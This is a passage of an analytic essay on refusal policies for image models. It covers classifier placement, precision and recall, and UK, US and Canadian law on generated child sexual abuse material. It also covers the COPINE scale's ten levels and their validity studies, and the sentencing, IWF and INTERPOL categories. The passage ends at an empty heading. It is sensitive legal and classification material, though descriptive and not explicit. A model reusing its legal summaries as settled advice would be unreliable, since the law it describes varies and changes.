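# Graded harm scales for image models: refusing lawful but sexualised images

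## Image models, refusal policies and the limits of the law

An image model is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from text or an uploaded picture. The provider, the company or group that offers the model, sets an output policy, the rules on what the model may produce. The least disputed rule in such a policy is a ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images that meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse or exploitation. The dispute is about lawful images that come close to meeting that definition. A provider can refuse only illegal images, or it can also refuse lawful ones it considers harmful. If it goes further than the law, it has to decide how much further, and a moderator or a program cannot tell from the word "harmful" alone which images to refuse.

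Police, courts and researchers already use severity scales, which sort images into ordered categories by how serious the graders consider them. Courts in England and Wales sentence offenders using three categories, all of which cover illegal images. The older COPINE scale has ten levels, and the lowest cover lawful pictures. A provider with the narrow policy could use the court categories alone. A provider with the wider policy would also need the lower COPINE levels, which researchers designed to describe collections of existing photographs rather than requests to an image model.

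### Where a model can refuse

A system can first refuse a request at the prompt, before the model generates an image. A classifier (a program that assigns a prompt or image to a category, usually with a score) rates the text, and the system declines if the score passes a cut-off the provider has chosen.

When the user wants an existing picture edited, the provider can also check the upload. One check compares the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with a list of known illegal images. UK police use hashes this way in their Child Abuse Image Database, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. Another check estimates whether the picture shows a real person, and whether that person is an apparent minor, someone who looks under 18. The system then has to assess the picture and the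 instruction together, because an edit that is acceptable for a photograph of an adult model may be unacceptable for a school portrait.

The last place to refuse is the finished image, which a classifier can examine before the user sees it. Severity scales fit best here, because they were designed for grading pictures. To use one at the prompt, somebody first has to describe the requests likely to lead to each grade, which no police scale does. Yet for the worst material the prompt is the better place to refuse, because a block on the finished image acts only after the model has produced it. English law makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and the courts read "make" broadly enough to include opening an email attachment or displaying a picture on a screen.

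### Counting the mistakes

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. Suppose users send 10,000 requests, of which the output policy forbids 100. The classifier flags 150 requests, and 90 of these are forbidden. The other 60 are false positives, requests that the classifier stops although the policy allows them. The 10 forbidden requests that it lets through are false negatives.

Precision is the share of flagged requests that were actually forbidden, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier flagged, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Lowering the cut-off score usually raises recall but reduces precision.

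Precision also depends on how rare forbidden requests are. If the same classifier, which catches nine in ten forbidden requests and wrongly flags about 0.6% of the others, receives 10,000 requests of which only 10 are forbidden, it catches 9 of those and wrongly flags about 60 others. Its precision drops to roughly 13%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the requests was forbidden.

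Measuring a classifier's errors requires first deciding which images it should block. If it blocks a sexualised but lawful image under a policy confined to illegal images, the block is a false positive and a case of overblocking (refusing or removing material that the policy was not meant to cover). Under a wider policy that also covers lawful sexualised images, the same block is correct.

### Is it a child, and is it indecent?

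The narrow policy leaves that decision to the law, but a legal classification also requires someone to judge whether the image shows a child and whether it is indecent. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) clearly separates these two judgments. In the study, one experienced researcher and four employees of a UK police force coded images from a completed criminal case, with considerable agreement but also considerable disagreement. Most of the difficulty came from the developmental stage of the person shown and from ambiguous context.

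Age is hard to judge from images of people close to 18. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cattaneo and others, in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists tried to tell whether sexually mature females in pornographic images were under or over 18. They did poorly, and no better than lay people. English courts do not admit expert evidence on the point, and the Crown Prosecution Service treats age as a question of fact for the jury. A wholly generated person has no birth date to discover, so a provider can judge only by appearance and has to decide in advance what its model should do when the figure could be 16 or 20.

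In England and Wales, the jury decides whether a photograph of a child is indecent by an objective standard. It takes the child's age into account but ignores the photographer's motive and the circumstances in which the photograph was taken, so the picture must be indecent in itself. This test suits image models rather well, because a classifier assesses only the finished image, with no photographer's motive to consider.

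Nudity is a poor guide to whether an image is illegal under English or American law. Kloess and colleagues recount that when English sentencing advisers adapted the COPINE scale for the courts, they dropped its lowest three levels because they reasoned that nudity alone did not indicate indecency. In a note to the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material*, Congress declared that an illegal "exhibition" need not involve nudity, or even outlines visible through clothing. A program that only detects bare skin would therefore flag a lawful bath-time photograph and miss an illegal photograph of a clothed child.

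### The threshold moves at the border

The point at which an image becomes criminal differs from country to country, most of all for generated images of children who do not exist.

The law in England and Wales applies largely regardless of whether the child in an image exists. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, confirms that this includes AI images. Prosecutors ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, making, sharing and possessing it are all offences, and police can grade it in the same three categories as a camera image, as the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* explains. Drawings, cartoons and obviously computer-made pictures fall under a separate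 offence of possessing a "prohibited image". That offence has a stricter test, since the image must be pornographic and of an obscene character, and must also be intimate or depict sexual activity.

The 2026 Act covers AI models as well as images. It makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The UK government says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not AI developers. Ministers also gain a power to let approved organisations possess such models for testing. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by the youth justice legal centre YJLC, gave 29 June 2026 as the date further offences under the Act were due to take effect.

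United States law on sexual images of minors starts from the injury to a real child. Federal law bans depictions of a minor in "sexually explicit conduct", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* on child exploitation defines as including sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genital, anal or pubic area. The meaning of "lascivious" depends partly on the court, so a photograph that is illegal in one federal circuit could be lawful in another. Many federal appeals courts let juries use a list of factors that a California judge drew up in 1986. In *United States v. Charles Hillie*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. chose a narrower meaning, under which the minor, or a person or thing shown with the minor, must exhibit sexual desire or an inclination to sexual activity.

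*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is still the controlling Supreme Court case on images of invented children. The Court had earlier allowed states to ban CSAM whether or not it was obscene, because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the injury. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck down this extension because that reasoning did not apply to images made without a child. The government had argued, among other things, that offenders could use such images to seduce children and that the images whet offenders' appetites, but the Court rejected both arguments. It left in place the part of the statute on altered pictures of real, identifiable children, remarking that these "implicate the interests of real children".

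Congress replied in 2003 with narrower wording, which covers computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Prosecutors can also use an obscenity statute, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, which does cover drawings and cartoons. The obscenity test is demanding, since the work as a whole must appeal to prurient interest by community standards, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a case about anime images, the Eighth Circuit held that it is no defence to a charge of receiving such obscene images that the child depicted does not exist.

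On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) upheld the dismissal of a charge for possessing photorealistic generated images at home. The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child. The judges relied on the 2002 ruling and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects private possession of obscene material in the home. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), they expressed unease about precedents older than the technology but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. The judge who wrote the opinion, joined by a colleague, also wrote separately to ask the Court for updated guidance, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026). In November, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026)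 was still urging the Court to clarify the law.

*Anderegg* still gives providers very little protection. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of transferring them to a minor, went ahead. A company whose servers generate a picture and deliver it to a customer looks much more like a producer or distributor than like a man alone in his house. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a private firm from refusing to generate an image. A provider may still find that the arguments that failed in 2002 as grounds for prison sentences are good enough for an output policy.

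Canadian law falls between the other two. According to Childlight (2025), a child-safety research institute, Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations of a person who is, or is represented as, a minor engaged in sexual activity, and images whose dominant characteristic is the exhibition, for a sexual purpose, of a minor's genitals or anus. The Code does not mention AI. But in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) the Supreme Court of Canada read "person" to include imaginary human beings, reasoning that such material poses a reasoned risk of harm to children whether or not it shows a real child. The American court rejected similar reasoning a year later. *Sharpe* also exempts works of imagination that a person creates alone and keeps private, but the judges did not have to consider whether a picture ordered from an image model counts as self-created. Childlight recommends that Parliament amend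 the Code to explicitly include AI-generated material, including images of fictitious children.

The lower limit of what is illegal also varies by country, even for images made without AI. An English court can treat erotic posing without any sexual activity as indecent, but the same image may fall outside the Canadian definition if it does not centre on the genitals or anus. INHOPE's *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (2024), from a network of 54 reporting hotlines in 50 countries, identifies classification as a particular difficulty of working across so many legal systems. In 2023 the network handled 785,322 reports and classified 69% as illegal. The other 31% does not measure how much lawful sexualised material exists, because it would also include mistaken reports of adult pornography.

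A provider with customers in many countries that wants to refuse only illegal images still has to decide which country's law to apply. It could apply each user's local law, and so produce images in one country that it refuses in another. Or it could apply the strictest law everywhere, and so refuse images that are lawful for many of the people requesting them.

### The images in between

A lawful sexualised image presents a person in a sexual way without being illegal. When the person appears to be a minor, the point at which such an image becomes illegal differs by country. No statute defines what separates lawful sexualised images of apparent minors from ordinary pictures of children.

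A picture of children at a swimming lesson, a picture of a toddler in the bath and a diagram in a paediatric textbook may all show a lot of skin, but they do not present the child sexually, so they belong outside the band. This makes it awkward to adopt the COPINE scale whole, because its first level includes family-album pictures that become a concern only through the way a collector has gathered and arranged them. A single request to an image model comes with no such collection. The band therefore has to be based on what the image itself shows, such as pose, framing and focus, much as the English indecency test is.

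Scales for grading images of children do not apply to lawful sexual content involving adults. If the people shown are plainly adults, and either consented or do not exist, a provider may permit or refuse the material as a matter of taste or brand. Two cases are harder to place. When a figure's age is uncertain, a cautious rule will wrongly refuse some images of young-looking adults, and a lax one will allow some images of apparent minors. The second case is a photograph of a real adult that someone else has sexualised without asking. Such an image can count as lawful where the law has not yet made it a crime, but the objection to it is the lack of consent between adults, which a scale for grading the abuse of children does not measure.

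## The COPINE scale and what its ten levels measure

The COPINE scale grades the pictures that adults with a sexual interest in children collect. Psychologists at University College Cork in Ireland published it in 2001. Merdian (2012), in *Offenders Who Use Child Sexual Exploitation Material*, called it the most widely accepted psychological measure of such material and knew of no alternative typology. The scale's first four levels depend partly on something other than the picture.

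### A description for people who could not look

COPINE stands for Combating Paedophile Information Networks in Europe. The project came out of a Child Studies Unit that the psychologist Max Taylor had led at Cork since 1989, according to The Irish Times' *UCC fights child abuse on the Net*. Interpol, police forces in Britain and the Netherlands, and the Irish Department of Justice helped fund it. European Sources Online listed the Dublin police and the Paedophile Unit of London's Metropolitan Police among the project's partners. Quayle, who was the project's director by 2008 and is one of the scale's three authors, writes in *The COPINE Project* (2008) that the early work with the London unit showed how much the images themselves mattered in child sexual exploitation.

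The researchers had an unusual legal advantage because Irish law allowed them to possess the material, as Taylor explained in *Borders Conference*, the proceedings of a meeting on the Canada–US border. Their computers automatically downloaded whatever people posted to about 60 newsgroups, which were public discussion boards on the early internet. This brought in between 5,000 and 7,000 pictures a week, about 1,000 of them CSAM. Staff looked through the pictures and wrote descriptions of them. By the time of Taylor's talk, the database held roughly 60,000 still pictures and more than 400 video clips.

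The sample is large but uneven. The team concentrated on levels 6 to 10, which cover the serious abuse, and collected the lower levels much less systematically. It also kept very little material showing children over about 12, because staff could not judge age accurately once puberty had begun. Taylor called the resulting figures for older girls "absolute nonsense" as a guide to what was in circulation. The database behind the scale therefore provided almost no evidence about images of people close to 18.

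Quayle gives a practical reason for writing a scale. Many countries make it a crime to possess these images, so most people who worked on internet cases outside specialist computer-crime units had never seen any. Police officers, child protection workers and judges still had to discuss what was on a suspect's computer, and they did so in highly subjective terms. With a numbered level and a fixed description, a probation officer could learn roughly what a detective had found without looking at it. Courts outside England and Wales began to borrow the scale for the same reason.

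### The ten levels

*Typology of paedophile picture collections* (Taylor, Holland and Quayle, 2001) sorts the pictures into ten levels. The table summarises the first six levels, and its last column lists what a grader would need to know but the picture may not show.

| Level | Name | Description in brief | Needed besides the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indicative | Non-sexualised pictures of children in underwear, swimwear or ordinary play, from family albums or commercial sources | How the collector keeps and arranges them |
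| 2 | Nudist | Naked or semi-naked children in appropriate nudist settings | Whether the source is legitimate |
| 3 | Erotica | Secretly taken photographs of children in safe places, showing underwear or some nakedness | Whether the photographer acted secretly |
| 4 | Posing | Deliberately posed pictures of children, clothed or not, where the amount, context and organisation suggest sexual interest | The rest of the collection |
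| 5 | Erotic posing | Deliberately posed pictures of children, clothed or not, in sexualised poses | Nothing |
| 6 | Explicit erotic posing | Pictures that emphasise the genital area, clothed or not | Nothing |

Level 7 covers sexual activity without an adult, level 8 sexual assault by an adult, level 9 more serious sexual assault by an adult, and level 10 images involving pain or animals.

The levels are not ordered by nudity, since a child can be naked at level 2 and fully clothed at level 6. They were not designed to match a legal boundary either. Taylor's slides for the border conference, *Child Pornography, the Internet and Offending*, put levels 1 to 5 under the heading "may not be illegal", and their continuation in his *Borders Conference* material labels levels 6 to 10 "probably illegal". English sentencing advisers later drew their own line lower, dropping only the first three levels.

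### The picture, the photographer and the collector

The last column of the table lists no requirements for levels 5 and 6 because a grader can decide those from the image alone. Among the lower levels, level 2 depends mostly on what the picture shows, with a condition about where it came from. Level 3 depends on how the photographer took it, and levels 1 and 4 depend on what a collector has done with it afterwards.

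Identical images of a child on a beach could be ungraded, level 1 or level 3 on the COPINE scale, depending on how they were taken and kept. In the parents' album, the photograph is an ordinary holiday picture that nobody has reason to grade. If a man with a sexual interest in children copies it and files it among several hundred similar ones, it becomes a level 1 picture, because the published description covers pictures whose "context or organisation" in a collection suggests that something is wrong. If a stranger took the photograph secretly, it could belong at level 3.

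Taylor showed his audience a real example, a picture of a girl on a boat, which he said was not CSAM. His team had kept it because it came from a newsgroup devoted to CSAM, where somebody had posted 20 or 30 pictures of the same child. The staff suspected that an illegal picture of her might turn up later, and he said similar suspicions had proved right several times. Such context is useful to an investigator, but the suspicion is about the child's safety and the intentions of the person who posted the pictures. It would be just as strong if the picture were even more ordinary.

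Words can change the meaning of a picture in the same way. Merdian recounts an example from the legal scholar Alisdair Gillespie, in which somebody adds a caption about sexual abuse to a non-sexual photograph of a girl. Most legal systems would not class the photograph as obscene, yet the caption plainly sexualises it.

The scale includes such innocuous material because it was meant to help researchers understand collectors, who do not collect only illegal images. *Perceptions of child pornography and its inherent harm* (Worth, 2016) cites a 1995 study by Dennis Howitt of 11 paedophiles, most of whom preferred pictures of clothed children to explicit material. The sample is too small to show how common this preference is, but it does show that a scale confined to illegal images would miss a good part of some collections. *Child Pornography* (Taylor, Quayle and Holland, 2001) accordingly distinguishes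 the legal meaning of a "sexualised" picture from its meaning to an adult with a sexual interest in children. According to Merdian, Taylor and Quayle also argued that lower-level pictures can be exploitative because they sexualise situations in which children are supposed to be safe.

That argument is strongest for level 3, where the photographer has intruded on a child at play. It is weaker for a catalogue picture, which a stranger may sexualise in private without anyone else noticing. In his slides, Taylor accepted that the police need a legal definition and that understanding offenders requires a wider psychological one, and he listed the "problem of becoming 'thought' police" as a drawback of the wider view. He also singled out level 3 as a dilemma.

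### Victimisation, seriousness and dangerousness

In the slides, Taylor described the typology as a ten-point scale of "increased deliberate sexual victimisation". The levels are therefore meant to rank what is done to the child. Quayle says the same, and adds that an image's place on the scale need not match its capacity to generate fantasies.

The word "deliberate" describes a different person's actions at different levels. At level 1 the person is the collector, who may never have met the child or the photographer. At level 3 it is the photographer, at level 5 whoever arranged the pose, and at level 8 an adult committing an assault in front of the camera. A child in a clothing catalogue was not harmed in the making of the picture, so if she is a victim at level 1, she became one later, probably without knowing it. One can defend calling both her situation and the assault at level 8 victimisation,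 but it is much harder to defend treating them as smaller and larger amounts of the same thing.

Taylor's slides list further factors, separate from the ten levels, that affect how severe the victimisation is. They are the size of the collection and how well the collector has organised it, whether the material is new or private, and the child's age. How the collector organises the material is already part of the definitions of levels 1 and 4, so a grader who followed the scheme literally would count it twice, once to place the picture and again to judge how bad the case was.

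Quayle is clear that the scale was not meant to measure how serious an offence is or how dangerous the offender is. Courts had begun to treat a high level as proof of a more serious offence, or even of a more dangerous offender, a trend she calls problematic. She writes that there was little evidence that a person who views images from the top of the scale is more likely to go on to abuse a child in person than one who views pictures of clothed children. Macpherson (2012), a forensic psychologist writing for Scottish lawyers, likewise says in *Assessing internet sex offenders* that people perceive COPINE as a scale of gravity, although nobody intended it as a scale of severity.

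Macpherson's wording is slightly too strong, since a scale of increasing victimisation does measure one kind of severity. Quayle's distinction is more useful, because a picture can record terrible harm to a child without helping a court much to predict what the man who downloaded it will do next. Similarly, a request that resembles a high level is worse than one that resembles a low level, but the levels give a provider no grounds for estimating how dangerous either user is.

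### Two attempts to test the order

The scale had been in use for about a decade when Merdian and three colleagues in New Zealand ran what they believed was the first test of whether other people would put its levels in the same order. They asked participants to rank written descriptions rather than real images, partly because the work could traumatise the participants and partly because the children pictured could not consent to this use of their images.

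The participants were 43 psychologists employed by New Zealand's Department of Corrections and 41 people recruited as postgraduate psychology students. In an online survey, they saw the ten descriptions in random order and ranked them from 1, the least intrusive, to 10, the most severe. The researchers had first rewritten the levels in plain English and asked six other students to match the new descriptions to the originals. The matches were close, although two students confused levels 2 and 3 and one confused levels 4 and 5.

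The 84 participants agreed very closely in their rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was .909, and was a little higher among the prison psychologists than among the students. The participants' combined order correlated with the published one at .952, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Participants ranked level 4, posing, second, which moved levels 2 and 3 up by one. They also swapped levels 7 and 8, ranking sexual activity without an adult above assault by an adult. The students' own rankings kept levels 7 and 8 in the published order, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Merdian suggests that participants may have thought it worse for a child to take an active part than to be a passive victim, or that the original definition of level 7 is too broad. The second explanation seems more likely because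 the description of level 7 covered a wider range of acts than that of level 8.

Worth repeated the exercise with people who had less training. Her 93 participants were all students at the University of Waikato, nine in ten of them undergraduates and nine in ten of them women. They ranked the same plain-English descriptions, and then said whether each kind of picture was harmful to the child in it. Judging by the most common placements, they arrived at this order:

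1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 7, 9, 10

The same two levels had moved to the same places. Seven people appeared to have ranked everything backwards, but Worth kept their answers because she could not be certain that they had misunderstood.

Merdian and her colleagues considered the ten levels empirically valid and thought they had merit for legal guidelines. Worth drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same result, seeing major disagreement about whether the scale represents ascending seriousness, especially at levels 2 to 4.

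### Why the agreement looks higher than it is

The arithmetic supports Worth, at least for the lower levels. A rank correlation over ten items gives the same weight to every part of the scale, so good agreement at the top can offset errors at the bottom. In the order above, level 4 has moved by two places and levels 2, 3, 7 and 8 by one place each. The squares of those moves sum to 8, so the standard formula for ten items gives 1 − (6 × 8)/990, or .952, the figure Merdian reported. If the participants had reversed the four lowest levels and left the other six in place, the squares would sum to 20 and the correlation would still be .88.

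Kendall's W has the same weakness. If a large group of raters all placed levels 5 to 10 exactly as published but ordered levels 1 to 4 at random, W would still be about .94, which is higher than the .909 in the New Zealand study. A high W for the whole scale is therefore compatible with no agreement about the levels that contain most of the lawful pictures.

Far fewer of Worth's participants put levels 2, 3 and 4 in their published places (30%, 20% and 14%) than levels 1, 6 and 10 (78%, 59% and 60%).

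Some of this disorder comes from the rewriting. The original level 4 depends on whether the amount, context and organisation of a collector's pictures suggest sexual interest. The plain-English version leaves out the collector and describes a child knowingly posing for the camera in a picture that is not "sexy" on its own, which could describe a school portrait. Level 1 also lost its collector, and its children became "normally dressed". The participants therefore never ranked the published level 4, which helps explain why they found the new version mild. Merdian herself proposed that such images might fit better under level 1 or level 5, depending on how sexualised they were. The rewriting unintentionally put participants in nearly the same position as an image model, which has no collection to assess, and level 4 almost disappeared as a separate grade.

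Merdian defined seriousness as the impact on the victim, but the instructions in the first study invited participants to imagine a judge deciding which cases deserved the most severe punishment. That is a question about the seriousness of an offence, the interpretation Quayle had warned against. Twenty-two of the 84 participants also gave the same rank to more than one level, although the instructions did not allow ties. Merdian thought that language difficulties might explain this, but some participants may have considered certain levels equally bad.

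Neither study asked anyone to assign an image to a level. People can agree that one description is worse than another but disagree about which one fits a given image.

### Is the lower end a scale at all?

A scale is ordinal if each step up means more of the same quality, even when the steps differ in size. Levels 5 to 10 of the COPINE scale come fairly close to this, although the order of levels 7 and 8 is doubtful. A grader can assign these levels from the image alone, and levels 5, 6, 9 and 10 kept their published positions in both New Zealand samples.

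It is hard to say what increases from level 2 through level 4. Level 3 adds a secretive photographer, but the picture may show less nakedness than one at level 2. Level 4 removes the secrecy and adds a pose and a collector. Quayle offers one candidate when she writes that the levels of victimisation are related to how far the child is involved in the photography. This would explain why the scale ranks a posed picture above a secret one, since a posed child is involved in a way that an unaware child is not.

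When Worth asked her students about harm, 18% called level 2 harmful, 55% level 3, 7% level 4, 61% level 5 and 89% level 6. The original scale places level 3 below level 4 because the child is less involved, but many of the students who objected to level 3 did so because the child did not know about the photograph. One participant was unsure how a picture could harm a child who never learned of it. The survey had told the students that the scale was for assessing offenders' collections. Worth admits this may have primed them to see harm at the lower levels, but priming does not explain why so few saw it at level 4.

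Both ways of ranking are reasonable. One is based on what the child went through in front of the camera and the other on the violation of the child's privacy, and the published descriptions don't settle which should come first. The levels may also overlap, since a secretly taken photograph can sit in a carefully organised collection and so have features of both level 1 and level 3. Merdian pointed out that nobody had shown the ten categories to be mutually exclusive.

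It would be safer, then, to treat levels 1 to 4 as four kinds of picture, each with its own reason for concern, and to rely on the numbering as a ranking only from level 5. Refusing "level 3 and above" means treating a level 4 picture as worse than a level 2 picture, but more than twice as many of Worth's students saw harm in level 2 as in level 4.

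## Where courts, hotlines and charities set the lower limit

The lowest COPINE levels depend partly on how somebody took or kept a picture, so institutions that wanted to grade images had to choose their own lower limits. Courts needed to set sentences, police forces needed to block the same files in many countries, and child-protection charities wanted websites to take pictures down. The limits they chose differ, and the charities now ask websites to remove pictures that no criminal court would convict anybody for possessing.

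### Two decisions in 2002

In 2001 the Court of Appeal in England and Wales asked the Sentencing Advisory Panel when offences involving indecent photographs of children should lead to prison. The *Panel's Advice to the Court of Appeal on Offences Involving Child Pornography* (2002) reduced COPINE's ten levels to five and ranked them by the harm done to the child. The Panel acknowledged that COPINE was not designed for courts, and it worried that ten levels would lead to needless disputes about which one an image belonged in.

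Level 1 of the Panel's scale covered "nudity or erotic posing, with no sexual activity" and combined COPINE levels 2 to 6. Its levels 2 to 5 covered sexual activity, rising from activity without an adult to sadism or bestiality. The Panel left out only COPINE level 1, because those pictures would not be indecent. It accepted that lawyers might argue about COPINE levels 2 and 3, which covered nudist and secretly taken pictures, but kept them in case a judge had to sentence someone whose conviction or guilty plea rested only on them.

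Three months later, in *Oliver & Ors, R. v* (2002), the Court of Appeal adopted most of this advice but removed COPINE levels 2 and 3. The judges said that neither nakedness in a legitimate setting nor secret photography makes an image pornographic "of itself". The final level 1 therefore covered only erotic posing with no sexual activity, which corresponds to COPINE levels 4 to 6.

Later summaries confuse the Panel's decision with the court's. Kloess and colleagues say the Panel dropped all three of the lowest levels, but it dropped one and the court dropped the other two. Macpherson describes level 1 of the court's scale as semi-nude or nude photographs, which is closer to the Panel's draft than to the judgment. The difference matters when citing the 2002 scale as a precedent for an output policy, because nudity alone was enough to place an image on the Panel's scale but not on the court's.

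The court's version is the more principled of the two, but a jury could still find a secretly taken photograph indecent, and the judge would then have had no obvious level for it. The Panel had kept the two levels to avoid this problem.

COPINE level 4 remained after both decisions, but its definition changed. The original definition relied partly on the rest of the collector's pictures. The Panel's table describes level 4 as "deliberate posing suggesting sexual content", which a judge can assess from one image. The court considered the collection separately. Careful organisation on a computer could make the offence more serious, but it did not move any image to a higher level. This avoided the double counting in Taylor's original scheme.

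The judges gave equal prominence to the level of the images and to what the offender had done with them. A small quantity of level 1 images kept for private use would normally bring a fine, and a large quantity would bring a community sentence. Showing the images to other people would usually be serious enough for a prison sentence.

The Court of Appeal's sentencing guideline also dealt separately with images made without a child. A fine was normally enough for a collection kept for private use if it consisted entirely of pseudo-photographs, whatever their level, and making them had involved no abuse or exploitation. The court allowed for exceptional cases, such as an image more grotesque than a camera could usually produce, and warned that pseudo-photographs could corrupt vulnerable viewers just as much as real ones. The levels describe what a picture shows, so a photograph and a convincing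 fake get the same level. A provider that borrows only the levels therefore omits the guideline's separate treatment of pseudo-photographs.

### From five levels to three categories

About a decade later the Sentencing Council, which by then wrote the guidelines for England and Wales, proposed replacing the five levels with three categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal and sadism, and category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity. The draft defined category C, the lowest, as "images of erotic posing".

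The Sentencing Council's *Sexual Offences Response to Consultation* reports 67 replies on indecent images and almost universal support for fewer grades. The national police panel that wrote the grading rules for investigators unanimously supported the reduction. Its members graded images every day, and most wanted no more than three categories, though a few would have accepted two or one.

The phrase "erotic posing" drew more disagreement. Magistrates in Oxfordshire objected that it put responsibility on the victim and might help offenders pass off indecent images as legitimate erotic art. A group of district judges thought "erotic" adopted the offender's view of himself as gentle. Other judges wanted to keep the phrase because everybody in court already knew what it meant. The Council worried that an image could be indecent without being posed or erotic. It finally defined category C as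 "other indecent images not falling within categories A or B", which also closed the gap left in 2002.

The Law Society and Suzanne Ost, a law professor at Lancaster University, warned that such broad wording could include innocent pictures parents take of their children. The Sentencing Council answered that judges use the guideline only after a conviction or guilty plea, when the indecency of the images is already established.

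Category C has no lower limit of its own and relies entirely on the jury's verdict. That works in a courtroom but not for an image model. A provider that decides to refuse "categories A to C" has adopted a limit without the procedure for locating it, so its moderators or classifier will have to make the jury's decision thousands of times a day.

The Council also stopped treating systematic storage of a collection as an aggravating factor, after the Law Society and the Internet Watch Foundation doubted that it reliably indicated anything. The size of the collection and attempts to hide it still counted. The collector's habits, which were central to the lower COPINE levels, had by then almost disappeared from the English scheme.

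### Two meanings of "level 1"

In *HM Advocate v Graham* (2010), a case in Scotland's High Court of Justiciary, police had recovered 80,205 different indecent images from a man's computers. The sentencing judge, following the prosecutors, said he was using the COPINE scale but wrongly described it as having five levels. He put 56,897 of the images, or 71%, at level 1.

Level 1 of the real COPINE scale covers ordinary, non-sexualised pictures of children, whereas level 1 of the English sentencing scale covers erotic posing, which is criminal. The judge plainly meant the English scale, but a reader who took the name "COPINE" literally would have concluded that most of this man's collection was lawful.

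Lord Gill, who gave the appeal court's leading opinion, noted signs of the same confusion in other Scottish cases. He held that it was no longer appropriate to refer to COPINE in sentencing. Prosecutors were to analyse images under the English guideline for as long as it remained the leading classification in the United Kingdom. The version then in force was a 2007 revision, which had kept the five levels but moved penetrative activity between children from level 2 to level 4.

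Scottish practice has since followed the English change. In Scottish Legal News' *Man with child porn ‘obsession’ wins appeal against imposition of extended sentence*, the sheriff describes the images by categories A, B and C. Northern Ireland has kept the older *Oliver* guidelines. Its judges adopted them in the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference (No 8 of 2009) Christopher McCartney* (2009) and reaffirmed them as settled authority in 2023. Someone who receives a set of images labelled "level 1" therefore needs to know who applied the label, where and when, before using it.

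Lawful pictures could still affect a sentence after COPINE was taken out of the guidelines. *The appropriateness of extended sentences* (2019), a note in a Scottish criminal law bulletin, examines an appeal over a sentence in which the court had taken account of "indicative" images, which the authorities had not classed as indecent. "Indicative" is COPINE's name for its first level.

### Half of the images are now category C

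The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. It grades images by the same three categories that courts use in sentencing. According to the IWF's *Severity of Images*, its staff recorded 449,298 images as CSAM in 2025, and half of them were category C, up from 29% in 2024.

The hotline says that its mix of categories depends on which websites its analysts search, which ones the public reports, and which batches it reviews from the Child Abuse Image Database, the British police collection. The total number of criminal images also fell in 2025, so a change in the batches could shift the percentages a good deal. The percentages therefore don't establish that offenders had turned to milder material.

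Two kinds of category C material arrive in bulk. The first is large sets of professional studio pictures, mostly of girls in sexual poses, with enough images and different victims to affect the statistics. The second is pictures of children, alone with a device, whom an offender has coerced remotely. Many of these are stills that offenders post as previews of longer videos, which go on to show category A or B abuse.

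The category describes the most serious activity visible in one file, so a low grade is a poor guide to how badly somebody treated the child. An assessor correctly places one of these stills in category C, even though the child in it may have suffered something that the same assessor would grade A or B after seeing the whole video. The IWF adds that its staff do not always find category A images the hardest to look at, because a child's visible distress, or a face they have seen many times, can affect them more.

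Unlike a generated picture of an invented child, an uploaded photograph may come from a video the provider has not seen, so the provider should be wary of treating a category C upload as a minor matter.

### INTERPOL's narrow baseline

A court can use a vague lower limit because a jury looks at the particular image, but a company that blocks files automatically in dozens of countries needs a category that leaves almost no room for argument. *Blocking and categorizing content*, from the international police organisation INTERPOL, defines such a category, called "baseline". The image must show a real child who appears prepubescent and contain serious sexual abuse, and three independent reviewers must have confirmed both points. INTERPOL says that material meeting these criteria is illegal in all 196 of its member countries.

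INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* (2021) words the test more concretely. The child must be real, "not animated or rendered", and look younger than 13. The image must either show the child taking part in or witnessing sexual activity, or clearly focus on the genital or anal area. The category therefore includes some images without sexual activity, which INTERPOL's phrase "serious sexual abuse" does not make obvious. Its lower limit is close to COPINE level 6, but only for real children who look younger than 13.

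INTERPOL keeps a list of hashes of baseline images, which companies can compare with the files on their networks. A separate list names web domains that carry the most severe material, so internet providers can block them. A mistaken entry on either list could affect every company that uses it, which is a good reason for requiring three reviewers.

The age limit has more to do with certainty than with harm, and INTERPOL does not suggest that the abuse of a 15-year-old is unimportant. Age is much harder to judge in adolescents, as Taylor's team in Cork had found. The list must work in every member country without legal advice, so it cannot include images that any of those countries permits or that three reviewers would disagree about.

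For image models, the most important criterion in INTERPOL's baseline is that the child must be real. A wholly generated picture therefore cannot qualify, however extreme it is. The hash list can help a provider check photographs that users upload, but a promise to block everything in the baseline would not cover images of invented children that its model might generate.

### Removing pictures that are not crimes

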